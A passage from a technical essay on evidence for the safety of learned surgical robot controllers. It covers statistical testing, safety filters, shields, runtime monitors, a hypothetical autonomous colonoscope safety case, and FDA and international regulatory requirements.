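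Unlike importance sampling, failure search does not yield a probability. If a search finds 40 failures in 1,000 runs, that does not imply a 4% failure probability, because the program deliberately looked for bad cases and did not track how common they are. Finding no failures does not put an upper bound on the probability either, since the program may have searched in the wrong place. However, the developer can use a search to find a dangerous situation and then estimate its probability by importance sampling on fresh runs. Any failure the search finds is also worth repeating on the real robot, because the fault may lie in the simulator.

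### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Prediction-powered inference combines many simulated runs with a small number of real ones. The developer runs some cases both ways, uses them to measure the simulator's error, and subtracts that error from the average of the large simulated set:

estimated real success = simulated success in many further cases + average of (real − simulated) over the paired cases

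Suppose a policy succeeds in 85% of 10,000 simulated cases. In 100 cases run both in the simulator and in reality, it succeeds 88 times in the simulator and 80 times in reality. Subtracting this 8-point gap from 85% gives an estimated real success rate of 77%. The estimate is lower than the 80% from the real trials alone because the paired cases were slightly easier than average, with a simulated success rate of 88% rather than 85%.

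Whether the method saves real trials depends on how often the paired outcomes disagree. If they disagree in 12 of the 100 cases, the variance of the differences is 0.114, compared with 0.16 for the real outcomes, and the same precision takes almost 30% fewer real trials. If they disagree in 24 cases, with the same totals of 88 and 80, the variance of the differences is 0.234, and the developer would do better to ignore the simulator.

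Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and put them down. They used 60 paired cases and up to 2,100 further simulations. When the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, the method saved more than 25% of the real trials, and at 0.59 it saved more than 20%. In a third setting the correlation was about −0.05, and the method saved no real trials.

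The guarantee requires the developer to draw all the cases at random from the conditions of use, and to choose at random which of them to run for real. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this because their additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. In surgery, the developer would also have to recreate each real case in the simulator. Zbinden and colleagues came close to this by starting each simulated run from the first camera image of a real one. Archived endoscope images might supply the additional simulated cases.

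The saving disappears when injuries are rare. As with the 299 pairs above, a few hundred paired trials without an injury leave the upper bound on the injury rate near 1%, no matter how many simulations follow.

### From past cases to the next patient

Conformal prediction gives a limit that the next case will probably stay within, without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose a network estimates the distance from an instrument to the bowel wall, and a developer records its largest error in each of 99 operations. If the 95th smallest of these errors is 3 mm, and the next operation is like the others, the largest error in that operation will be at most 3 mm with a probability of at least 95%. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 95 of them it does not exceed the 95th smallest of the old errors.

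This method needs no model of the network, but the next operation must come from the same source as the 99. A limit that holds with 99.9% probability would take 999 operations. The 95% is an average over all patients, so if 5% of patients bleed heavily, the network could exceed the limit in every one of them and the 95% would still hold.

Distributionally robust bounds allow future cases to differ from the test cases, up to a set limit. Suppose a trial of 299 operations without a failure has put the failure probability at no more than 1%. Future patients differ from the trial population only in how common each type of case is, and no type is more than three times as common as it was in the trial. The failure probability among future patients is then at most 3 × 1% = 3%, because each type's contribution to it can at most triple.

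Multiplication does not help if the trial left out some types of patient. Suppose 5% of future patients have a condition that the trial excluded. The robot might fail on all of them, so the bound becomes about 1% + 5% = 6%. More trials on the original population could not bring it below 5%.

In both cases, the calculation requires the distance between the two populations, which the trial cannot measure. Hospital records can show how common inflamed gallbladders are, but not how common unrecorded differences are. The distance between dead tissue and living patients is the largest possible because no specimen has blood flow and every patient does, so the upper bound on the failure probability is 100%.

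A developer who wants to use tests on dead tissue must show that the missing blood flow and breathing hardly affect what the robot does. One way to express this, from Cleaveland and colleagues, is to compare how two systems move instead of which cases they meet. Suppose an instrument stays at least 3 mm from an artery in 99% of tests. If its path in a living body always stays within 2 mm of its path in the corresponding test, it will stay at least 1 mm from the artery in 99% of live operations. They tried the approach on a model racing car and an underwater vehicle, and estimated the difference in motion from recorded runs of the two systems being compared.

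For surgery, those recordings would have to include operations on living bodies. Yee and colleagues operated on four live rabbits. Even if the paths in all four had stayed within 2 mm of those in matched tests on dead tissue, up to 53% of rabbits could still show a larger difference, at 95% confidence.

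## How can proofs and tests support one claim?

Developers cannot yet prove that a large camera-guided policy is safe, and trials would take too long to establish very low failure rates. They can get further by placing a small program, simple enough to prove correct, between the policy and the motors. The proof relies on a few assumptions about the sensors and motors, and tests measure how often those assumptions hold.

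### Limiting the network's commands

The small program is a safety filter. At each step it checks the network's command against a few measured quantities, such as the distance to a wall, and replaces any command that would break the limit with the closest one that wouldn't. The proof covers only the filter and the robot's motion, and it allows for any command from the network. It therefore applies to a network with 4,000 parameters or one with 7 billion, and it still holds after retraining.

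Suppose a tool is at distance d from a wall, and the filter limits its approach speed to g × d. With g = 2 per second, the limit is 8 mm/s at 4 mm, 4 mm/s at 2 mm, and zero at the wall. Because the gap never shrinks faster than this limit, a tool that starts d₀ away is still at least d₀ × e^(−gt) away after t seconds. A tool that starts 4 mm away is at least 0.54 mm away after one second, and it never reaches the wall.

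This rule is the simplest case of a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive in the permitted region and zero at its edge. Here h is the distance. The filter keeps h from falling faster than g × h, which makes "h is at least zero" an invariant. The method works only if every state has a permitted command. The simulated colonoscope could neither stop nor reverse, so no filter could have kept it off the wall.

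Real tools have imperfect sensors and respond late. The next table adds these complications one at a time, for a reading of 4 mm and g = 2 per second.

| Assumption added | Calculation | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reading, immediate response | 2 × 4 | 8 mm/s |
| The reading may be wrong by 1 mm | 2 × (4 − 1) | 6 mm/s |
| The tool keeps moving at 6 mm/s for 0.1 s before it obeys | 2 × (4 − 1 − 0.6) | 4.8 mm/s |
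| The wall may also approach at 2 mm/s | 2 × (4 − 1 − 0.6 − 0.2) − 2 | 2.4 mm/s |

In the second row, the true distance could be as little as 3 mm, so the filter uses 3 mm. In the third, the tool could move another 0.6 mm before the new command takes effect. In the last, the wall could move 0.2 mm during the delay, and the filter then subtracts the wall's speed from the permitted closing speed. If the result is negative, the tool has to retreat.

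Each command also stays in force until the next one. If commands come 0.1 seconds apart, the tool and wall together can close at most 2 × 0.1, or one fifth, of the gap the filter assumes. The argument fails if a command lasts longer than half a second, because the tool and wall could then close the whole gap before the filter acts again.

If an arm reaches the commanded speed gradually, the guarantee also requires its speed error to die away at a rate λ greater than g. The arms in the rabbit operations had a time constant of 205 milliseconds, so λ was about 4.88 per second. Leaving aside their additional 85-millisecond delay, they would meet this condition with g = 2 but not with g = 6. With g = 2, the arm's speed at 4 mm could initially differ from the commanded speed by up to (4.88 − 2) × 4 = 11.5 mm/s without breaking the guarantee.

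In three dimensions, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted velocity closest to the one the network outputs. If the network outputs 8 mm/s towards the wall and 6 mm/s along it, and the limit towards the wall is 4.8 mm/s, the filter reduces the first speed to the limit and leaves the second unchanged. It applies all the limits together, which avoids the corner fault that the skull-base team found when their program applied corrections one at a time. However, several limits can conflict so that no command satisfies them all.

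### Filters on surgical policies

Hu and colleagues applied a filter of this kind to the output of several surgical policies, first on a simulated da Vinci robot and then on a real one. They had no exact equations for the robot's motion, so they trained a small network on 100 demonstrations per task to predict it. The filter keeps the instrument's tip out of a spherical or cylindrical no-go zone and keeps the robot close to states in the demonstrations, where the predictions should be accurate. It tightens both limits by the largest prediction errors the researchers recorded.

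The table shows the results for the cylindrical zone, with 60 simulated runs per row. One policy was trained by reinforcement learning guided by demonstrations. The other is a diffusion policy, a network trained by imitation that starts with a random motion and removes noise from it step by step.

| Task | Policy | Task completed without filter, ignoring collisions | Runs with a collision, without filter | Runs with a collision, with filter | Task completed without a collision, with filter |
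|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a needle | Reinforcement | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Reach a needle | Diffusion | 100% | 58% | 12% | 50% |
| Retrieve gauze | Reinforcement | 72% | 72% | 0% | 68% |
| Retrieve gauze | Diffusion | 73% | 75% | 18% | 20% |
| Pick up a needle | Reinforcement | 94% | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Pick up a needle | Diffusion | 99% | 100% | 5% | 12% |
| Move a block between pegs | Reinforcement | 73% | 57% | 0% | 65% |
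| Move a block between pegs | Diffusion | 99% | 100% | 10% | 65% |

For the reinforcement-learning policy, the filter removed every collision and only modestly reduced success at picking up the needle, except with a spherical zone, where success fell from 94% to 62%. The diffusion policy did much worse, picking up the needle in only 12% of the filtered runs, though it almost always succeeded when collisions did not count. The filter may have pushed the instrument off the demonstrated paths and into situations the policy had not learned to handle.

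The collisions that remained are more troubling, because Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts safe stays safe. At least one of the proof's assumptions must have failed in those runs. The proof assumes that the prediction error never exceeds the largest recorded value while the robot stays near the demonstrations, but later errors can exceed that value. Larger prediction errors alone do not explain which policy collided, because in the needle-reaching task the filtered diffusion policy had smaller errors than the filtered reinforcement-learning policy, yet only the diffusion policy collided.

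If the runs were independent, zero collisions in 60 would put the collision probability below 4.9% with 95% confidence. On the real robot, the unfiltered policy entered the no-go zone in all ten trials and the filtered policy in none. With the same assumption and confidence level, this only puts the filtered policy's probability of entering the zone below 26%. The researchers also supplied the zones' shapes and positions, and the limits apply only to the tip, so the shaft could still cross a zone.

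The filter added less than 3 milliseconds of computing time for the reinforcement-learning policy. The choice of g mattered more. Raising g from 5 to 25 on a path-following task reduced the average margin from 99 mm to 48 mm, because a higher g lets the tool approach faster and leaves less room to correct an error.

*Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation* (Kim, Iturrate and colleagues, 2025) applies a barrier function to cutting out early tumours in the digestive tract. A surgeon wants to remove each tumour in one piece, so the filter surrounds every tumour with a sphere that the cutting tool must not enter. Where spheres overlap, the filter uses one smooth boundary that encloses them all. In simulation, the robot cut around one tumour without damaging it or a close neighbour. The method assumes that another system has located the tumours and that the arm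 tracks commanded speeds well.

The better argument for using barrier functions instead of older virtual boundaries is that barrier functions change the command smoothly, whereas a boundary that acts abruptly can jerk the tool and damage tissue. Another argument is that older virtual boundaries lack formal guarantees, but the skull-base robot's virtual boundaries came with a machine-checked proof.

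### Shields

A shield is a filter for a system that chooses from a list of moves. The designers write a rule such as "never collide", and a program uses a model to work out which moves would break the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how a shield can either give the learner a list of safe moves to choose from or check the learner's chosen move and replace it if it is unsafe.

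Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield on navigation tasks. They trained more than 250 networks for each task and kept the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for every one. In a further comparison on one task, the networks collided at rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and never collided with one. The shield overrode between 5% and 11% of their moves and multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40.

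Most of that time went to checking moves that were already safe. The researchers therefore used a verifier in advance to find the inputs on which the network was provably safe, and ran the shield only on the rest. The method suits networks small enough to verify, so it would help a dosing controller more than an image-based surgical policy.

Developers can also train the network with the shield in place. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program calculates the risk of every move in a simulated grid world and blocks those above a threshold. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, agents learned early to avoid lava and fell in only a few times. An unshielded agent earned a reasonable score but kept falling in throughout training. Calculating these risks requires a model of every state, which is not available for bleeding tissue.

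### Monitors that raise an alarm

A runtime monitor watches the system and raises an alarm, and a clinician or backup controller then has to act. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained several diffusion policies on the same simulated needle insertions. The policies tend to disagree more on unfamiliar scenes than on familiar ones, so the monitor uses strong disagreement as a signal to return control to the surgeon.

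The monitor reacted to every disturbance the researchers tried, but sometimes late. In one trial the robot dropped the needle at step 8, and the alarm came at step 30. The needle was mostly hidden behind the instrument or the tissue model, so the images changed little. The researchers set the monitor's statistical test at a 5% significance level, so about one in 20 checks under normal conditions raises a false alarm. If those checks were independent, a run of 20 would contain at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

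Empleo and colleagues added a barrier function to keep the needle from tearing out of the wound when the monitor misses a problem. Because of limits in their simulator, they applied it only to a recorded path. Combining the barrier function with the monitor makes sense as a design, but their experiments do not show the two working together, since the alarms also did not stop the robot.

*Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) presents a monitor for robots that surgeons steer by hand. The monitor identifies the surgeon's current gesture from the robot's movements, then looks for errors typical of that gesture. Its F1 score, which combines missed events and false alarms, was 0.88 for faults and 0.76 for human errors, where 1 is perfect. If missed events and false alarms were equally common, the monitor would miss 12% of faults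 at a score of 0.88. A safety claim that relies on such a monitor has to include its miss rate.

Monitors can also perform small proofs during operation. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) compute the states a system could reach in the near future and check whether a barrier function remains valid there. The check must look ahead by two sampling intervals plus the time needed to stop, because one interval passes while the check runs and another before the next verdict arrives. With readings every 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, that is 0.5 seconds. They tested the method on a simulated satellite. The method avoids verifying the whole range of states in advance but still needs reliable limits on the system's motion.

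### Rehabilitation robots

Limits are easier to write for a device strapped to an arm, because designers know the safe range of each joint. *Neurotremor* (2025) describes a wearable arm device that adapts its level of assistance to the user and passes each motor torque through a filter on joint angles. The published condition uses only the joint's angle, but a torque changes the joint's speed gradually, so the filter can act too late unless it predicts the speed ahead. A safer condition would also account for how far the joint turns while stopping, like the braking rule for an instrument near an artery.

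*ATP* (2026) limits energy instead. Its controller for an upper-limb exoskeleton tracks the energy available for assistance in an "energy tank". In a test with a wearer, the researchers started the elbow joint with a nearly empty tank. Because of the limit, the exoskeleton at first compensated only for its own friction and dynamics, and the wearer got no active help until they pushed in the direction of movement. Learned assistance is at an earlier stage. *Myoelectric Control for Upper-Limb Exoskeletons* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly explore reinforcement learning in simulation or offline, and calls for work on real devices under explicit safety constraints.

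### Joining a conditional proof to a tested probability

The proof of a filter is conditional. For example, it might state that if the sensing error stays below 1 mm and the arm obeys within 0.1 seconds, the tool never leaves its permitted zone. A breach can then happen only if at least one of the two assumptions fails, so

probability of a breach ≤ probability that the sensing error is too large + probability that the arm responds too late.

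Adding the two failure probabilities is valid even if both failures have the same cause, so Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying them does not apply. If smoke caused both failures at once, the sum would only overstate the risk.

Suppose a developer wants to claim fewer than one breach in 1,000 procedures, with 95% confidence. The developer can allow each assumption to fail in one procedure in 2,000, and test each at 97.5% confidence. Each test then has at most a 2.5% chance of producing a false bound, so the chance that either does is at most 5%. The number of failure-free procedures needed per assumption is

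ln(0.025) / ln(1 − 1/2,000) = 7,376.

If one procedure in the test breaks the assumption, the requirement rises to about 11,100.

The unit of testing has to be a whole procedure, because the proof applies only if its assumption about sensor error holds throughout. A robot that reads its sensor five times a second for 20 minutes takes 6,000 readings. If one reading in 2,000 were wrong by more than 1 mm, a procedure would contain three such errors on average. The developer should therefore record the largest error in each procedure.

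If the developer checks both assumptions in the same procedures, 2,995 without a failure of either are enough. The budget has to be split only when separate tests check the two assumptions. The proof can make the cases much cheaper, though it does not reduce their number, since 2,995 breach-free procedures would support the same claim directly. Engineers can test the arm's response on a bench, and they may be able to test the sensing on recordings. They can also keep the results when they retrain the policy, provided the new policy does not change what the sensors see or how hard the arm has to work.

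The developer need not split the failure budget equally. If bench tests are cheap, the developer can allow the arm one failure in 10,000 procedures and the sensing nine in 10,000. The bench tests then have to reproduce the movements of 36,887 procedures, but the number of recordings needed falls to 4,097.

The developer also chooses the error limit. Raising it from 1 mm to 3 mm makes violations rarer, but the filter then forbids any approach when the reading is 3 mm or less. A developer who picks the limit using one set of recordings should test it on another.

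In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) similarly propose that developers establish statistical guarantees for learned components, then use them to support a claim about the whole system. Unlike a violation rate, their approach weights each error by how often its input occurs in use.

### Testing perception on recordings

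A perception network estimates a quantity, such as the distance to the wall, from an image. The estimate's accuracy doesn't depend on what the robot does next, so engineers can test the network without risk to patients by running it on recordings of procedures that clinicians performed. Ordinary endoscope videos don't include the true distance needed to check the estimates, so engineers would have to collect recordings with an extra depth sensor or a tracked camera.

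The test is invalid if the robot's camera would capture different views from those in the clinicians' recordings. A robot might move faster and blur the image, or travel closer to the wall than a careful endoscopist would. Its mistakes can also lead to views that no recording contains, such as those from a lens pressed against the tissue.

A subtler problem arises when the robot uses the estimates to decide where to go. Suppose there are 5 mm of free space in each of five directions, and each estimate is independently 1 mm too high or too low with equal probability. In recordings, half of the estimates are too high. But if the robot steers towards the largest estimate, the one it acts on is too high 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), because choosing the largest favours estimates that are too high. In the same way, an excessive error that affects one estimate in 2,000 could affect one choice in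 400. The developer can guard against this by counting a recording as a failure if the error is too large in any direction at any moment.

A filter can help keep the test valid by confining the robot to conditions that the recordings cover. Hu and colleagues' second limit is meant to do this, but it restricts only the instrument's position and angle, and an unfamiliar patient can produce an unfamiliar image from a familiar position. The developer also needs recordings from supervised runs in which the robot does the steering.

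### A safety case for an autonomous colonoscope

A safety case sets out which evidence supports each part of a claim. The example here is a hypothetical colonoscope that advances through the colon by itself while an endoscopist watches. It can stop and reverse, and the endoscopist removes any polyps by hand.

| Hazard | Main support | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Perforation by the advancing tip | Proof, with tested assumptions | The filter stops the tip before it pushes into the wall; distance errors and stopping times stay within their limits |
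| Missed bleeding | Testing | The detector raises an alarm in recordings of patients who bled |
| Loss of image | Human supervision, after an automatic stop | The tip stops without a usable image; endoscopists clear the view or withdraw safely |
| Software fault | Proof, with fault tests | The filter's code respects the limit for every command; the motors stop if commands cease |

For **perforation**, the proof uses the distance rule, and the limit of one breach in 1,000 procedures still applies. The brightness properties that Corsi and colleagues verified would not be enough, because brightness is an uncertain guide to distance. The minimum permitted distance also has to be small enough for the tip to pass through a bend, or the filter will stop the examination.

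The claim must say "by the advancing tip" because the endoscope can also perforate the colon in other ways. Its shaft can form a loop and press on the colon behind the camera, and removing a polyp can damage the wall without any forward motion. To claim that all perforations together occur in fewer than one procedure in 1,000, the developer would need a third share of the budget for perforations that happen while both assumptions hold. With equal shares, each part would take 12,281 failure-free cases, and the cases for the third part could come only from live procedures. Testing the total perforation rate directly would then be quicker.

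**Missed bleeding** is a failure of detection, so no limit on the robot's movement can prevent it. Developers can test the detector on recordings of procedures in which the patient bled. If it raises an alarm in all 299 recordings, its probability of missing a bleed is at most 1% with 95% confidence. If bleeding occurs in no more than 2% of procedures, the robot would miss a bleed in at most one in 5,000 procedures. This assumes that the robot examines the patient as thoroughly as the endoscopists in the recordings did. A robot that withdraws too quickly might never point its camera at the bleeding.

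**Loss of image** happens when fluid or stool covers the lens. The filter can treat a missing distance reading as zero and stop the tip, and a developer can prove that it always does so. An image that looks usable but gives a wrong distance is harder to detect and belongs with the sensing errors in the perforation budget.

After the robot stops, the endoscopist takes over. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots in clinical care, recommends that a robot slow, stop or hand back control in this way when its uncertainty rises. The handover needs its own evidence, which researchers could gather by blanking the screen at random moments in simulated examinations. They could measure how long endoscopists take to respond and whether the colon's movement presses its wall against the stopped tip before they do.

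A software fault in the large network matters less if the filter and a timer run on a separate processor. The filter limits any wrong command, and the timer stops the motors if no command arrives. Both programs are short enough to verify, like the skull-base robot's code. Engineers still have to test the hardware by cutting power and disconnecting cables. The separation is incomplete if the filter and the network depend on the same camera, because one bad image can then cause errors in both.

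Existing robotic colonoscopes leave the decisions to the endoscopist. Neptune Medical (2026) reports no adverse events during 14 days of follow-up among the first 50 patients examined with its Triton system, and the company announced US clearance for the device in September 2026. With no adverse events in 50 patients, the probability of one is below 5.8% per patient, with 95% confidence. That is reasonable first evidence for a device under a doctor's control, but it is far from a bound of one in 1,000. It also doesn't show how an autonomous version would steer.

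### Harms that cannot be written as limits

The main objection to safety filters is that they cover only harms that can be expressed as limits on measured quantities, such as speed, force, position and dose. Clipping the wrong duct can't be expressed this way, because the robot can do it gently, at the right speed and inside the permitted region. A filter also cannot supply an action that the policy leaves out, such as stopping a bleed.

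Some researchers respond by training the filter as well. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) covers filters that detect harms such as spilling a bag's contents directly from camera images. One filter of an earlier type prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag, and the paper proposes a method that intervenes more smoothly. Better training may reduce such interference, but a trained network still determines what counts as a spill, so the developer has to test that network just like the policy. *BiliVLA* also depends on testing, because its policy learns to retreat from the wall and no separate component enforces the retreat.

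It is more dependable to have a person make the difficult judgement and have the filter enforce it as a limit. A surgeon can mark the bile duct, and the filter can then keep the cutting tool 5 mm from the mark. The surgeon then bears the risk of misidentifying the duct, as in ordinary surgery. This approach also adds the assumption that the mark stays aligned with the tissue, which is difficult to check even for bone, which deforms far less. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, describe an automatic check of the match between scans and patient that failed in over 6% of cases. In their own study of spine surgery, people could tell larger alignment errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to verify the alignment reliably. A developer who relies on a surgeon's mark therefore has to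 measure how far it drifts during an operation and include that distance in the filter's margin.

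## What evidence do medical regulators ask for?

The developer of the hypothetical colonoscope would have to submit its safety case to a regulator before selling the device. Manufacturers of medical robots mainly supply test results, clinical data and a documented risk analysis. No US, European or international rule now in force requires a formal proof, and none sets a failure rate or confidence level that a learned controller must meet. The manufacturer usually proposes these numbers, and the regulator decides whether they are good enough.

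### How FDA authorises a surgical robot

FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). A Class II device usually reaches the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If no comparable device exists, the manufacturer can take the De Novo route. FDA then sets conditions, called special controls, for the new type of device, and later manufacturers can use that device as their comparison. A Class III device needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer has to show safety and effectiveness directly. In the slides *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, FDA official Agler (2026) warns that adding autonomy to a Class II device can make it subject to premarket approval.

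The amount of evidence varies widely. Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments* reports that the manufacturer supplied bench tests and no clinical data for the da Vinci instruments that let surgeons feel the force at the tip. To remove a precaution about prostate surgery from the da Vinci label, the manufacturer used the records of 24,350 patients, according to Innolitics' *da Vinci Xi Surgical System (IS4000); da Vinci X Surgical System (IS4200)*. The records showed that survival after robot-assisted surgery was non-inferior to survival after other surgery, meaning that the analysis ruled out a disadvantage larger than a chosen margin. FDA therefore accepts statistical claims with explicit bounds, but this one relied on years of operations by surgeons, and a new autonomous robot has no such history.

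Virtual Incision's surgical robot went through the FDA's De Novo process in February 2024. Its special controls, reproduced by Innolitics (2024), include tests of motion accuracy, instrument reliability, heat damage to tissue and access to the workspace. The list sets no pass criteria for these tests. The manufacturer must also collect data after launch and summarise them in the labelling.

The special controls for that robot include "software verification", which in regulation means confirming with objective evidence that software meets its requirements. This is broader than the term's meaning in this field of research. Engineers usually supply tests and code reviews. A machine-checked proof, like the one for the skull-base robot, would also be objective evidence, so a manufacturer may submit one but is not required to.

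### Robots that act on their own

In September 2026, FDA published draft guidance on submissions for robotically assisted surgical devices. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists its topics, which include system stability, latency, position control, software, cybersecurity and clinical data, but not formal proof or numerical failure rates. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA wants to finalise the guidance in the fiscal year that began in October.

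The FDA draft applies to robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) reports that it excludes autonomous robots and robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room. FDA notes, however, that some of the recommendations may be relevant to those robots. A developer of a learned suturing policy therefore has useful advice on measuring latency but no official advice on how many sutures to test.

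Industry and patient groups have asked FDA to address questions about animal testing and simulation in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. These questions matter even more for learned controllers, because developers train and choose many of them in simulators. The gap between simulated and real success varies widely from study to study, so useful guidance would have to specify how manufacturers should measure that gap, as well as whether simulated runs count as evidence.

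FDA held a workshop on the excluded robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. According to FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the aim was to hear from manufacturers, clinicians and patients. The agenda covered terminology, technical considerations, benefits and risks, and future policy, so any rules will take some time.

Agler's slides give the best indication of what FDA reviewers might expect in the meantime. The risks they list include that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it, and that users may lose track of what the device is doing or defer to it when it is wrong. To offset such risks, Agler suggests human factors testing, bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, and algorithm validation. This list also omits formal verification, though algorithm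 validation could include it.

The most autonomous surgical example in the slides is Moon Surgical's Maestro, which uses machine learning to recognise an instrument and moves the camera to keep the instrument centred in the picture. A mistake usually spoils the surgeon's view without cutting anything.

Regulatory guidance is clearer for drug-dosing controllers. Citeline's *Four More Guidance Documents Released* reports that FDA has issued final guidance on physiologic closed-loop control devices, which adjust treatment based on a patient's measurements. Automatic insulin pumps are a familiar example, and a pump version of the vancomycin controller would be another.

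### Examining software like a physician

In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (models that produce new content resembling their training data). FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not set out the evidence the agency will expect.

FDA says in its paper that manufacturers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs, but that the range of inputs to a generative device may be "too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Medical boards face the same difficulty with doctors, since no exam covers every patient a doctor will meet. FDA is therefore considering a competency-based approach, modelled loosely on how physicians qualify.

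The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts, from giving information to acting with no supervision, and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output are. In one of the paper's examples, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA has not explained how these two factors relate to Classes I to III, or how much testing each combination would require.

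A manufacturer would first put the finished device through benchmarks. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements, among them recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses by weight and kidney function, giving consistent answers on repeated runs, and waiting for human approval before an irreversible action. The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. FDA designed them with software in mind, and most would reveal little about a robot that touches tissue:

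| Form of confirmation | Procedure | What it could show about a surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes data from past patients | Errors in recognising anatomy and in single commands |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but its outputs do not affect care | The same errors, in current patients |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | Almost nothing about handling tissue |
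| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's outputs in real cases | Whether single decisions look right |
| Prospective study | Clinicians use the device on patients under a study plan | Closed-loop behaviour, including recovery from errors |

Shadow deployment suits a dosing adviser well, because a developer can compare each suggested dose with the one the doctor gave. It is much weaker for surgery, because the tissue responds to the surgeon's actions and not the robot's. The test therefore never shows what the robot's sensors would have recorded after its own first mistake. Only the evidence in the last row of the table supports a closed-loop claim.

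It is also unclear whether the paper covers learned robot controllers. FDA's definition of generative AI refers to images, video, audio, text and other digital content. A diffusion policy generates motions much as an image generator produces a picture, but a motion is not obviously "content".

#### Does the comparison with doctors hold?

Exams work for doctors partly because examiners know how people generalise. A surgeon who recognises the bile duct in thirty patients will still recognise it through a different make of camera. The phase-recognition program in the rabbit study failed when the camera changed, so a learned controller needs to be tested on changes that no examiner would think to include in a surgeon's exam.

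Doctors continue to learn under supervision after their exams. A supervised trial is a reasonable equivalent for a learned controller, provided the developer counts every time the surgeon takes over.

For outputs with no single right answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel's consensus or with "a median clinician in practice". The median doesn't work for rare injuries. If keyhole surgeons cause a bile duct injury in 0.23% of operations and each performs 50 a year, about 89% of them will cause none in a given year (0.9977^50). The median surgeon's record is then zero injuries, and no finite trial can show that a robot's injury rate is zero. A developer should instead compare the robot with the average rate across all surgeons.

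FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, expects to be the main difficulty in clinical confirmation. Lenz also criticises the paper for not explaining how a manufacturer should derive its acceptance criteria, which arguably comes before choosing the tests. DHInsights raises the related question of what counts as "good enough", since human clinicians face no strict limit on the number of errors they may make.

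For small networks, formal verification solves the problem of the huge range of inputs that worries FDA, but none of the ten elements or five forms of confirmation is a proof. FDA has authorised at least one device whose design principle is similar to that of a safety filter constraining a learned robot policy. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, which is built on a language model. Innolitics describes the device as conversation on the outside with a deterministic protocol on the inside.

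### International standards

ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Manufacturers have to identify hazards, estimate each risk, reduce it and check that the reduction worked. They must also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard does not specify acceptable levels. If they cannot estimate the probability of a harm, they have to evaluate the risk from its possible consequences.

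A proof with tested assumptions can supply one of the probabilities in a risk estimate. Suppose a developer has shown that a filtered endoscope presses into the colon wall in at most 1 in 1,000 procedures, and clinical data show that at most 5% of such contacts perforate the wall. The probability of perforation from this cause is then at most 1 in 20,000 per procedure. The manufacturer still has to argue that this risk is acceptable.

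Lenz compares the FDA's two-axis grid with ISO 14971, because a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when there is less supervision. The comparison is only approximate, because it uses the degree of autonomy in place of a probability that nobody has measured. An autonomous pump with a proven dose limit might be less likely to cause an overdose than a supervised pump without one.

IEC 62304, a standard for developing medical software, sorts software into Classes A, B and C according to the worst injury a failure could contribute to. It assumes that the failure will happen, on the grounds that experts did not agree on how to estimate the probability of software failures by traditional statistical methods. A developer therefore cannot move a surgical policy out of Class C by showing a low failure rate in trials. Since a 2015 amendment, manufacturers have been able to consider safeguards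 outside the software system when they assign the class, which favours a filter and a timer on a separate processor. The standard doesn't prescribe a method for checking individual units of code, so a proof can serve there, but the manufacturer still has to test the complete system.

IEC 80601-2-77 covers the basic safety and essential performance of surgical robots as electrical equipment. Essential performance means the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. Test laboratories check compliance mainly by inspecting and testing the equipment. The standard sets no failure rate for a controller's decisions.

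### European law

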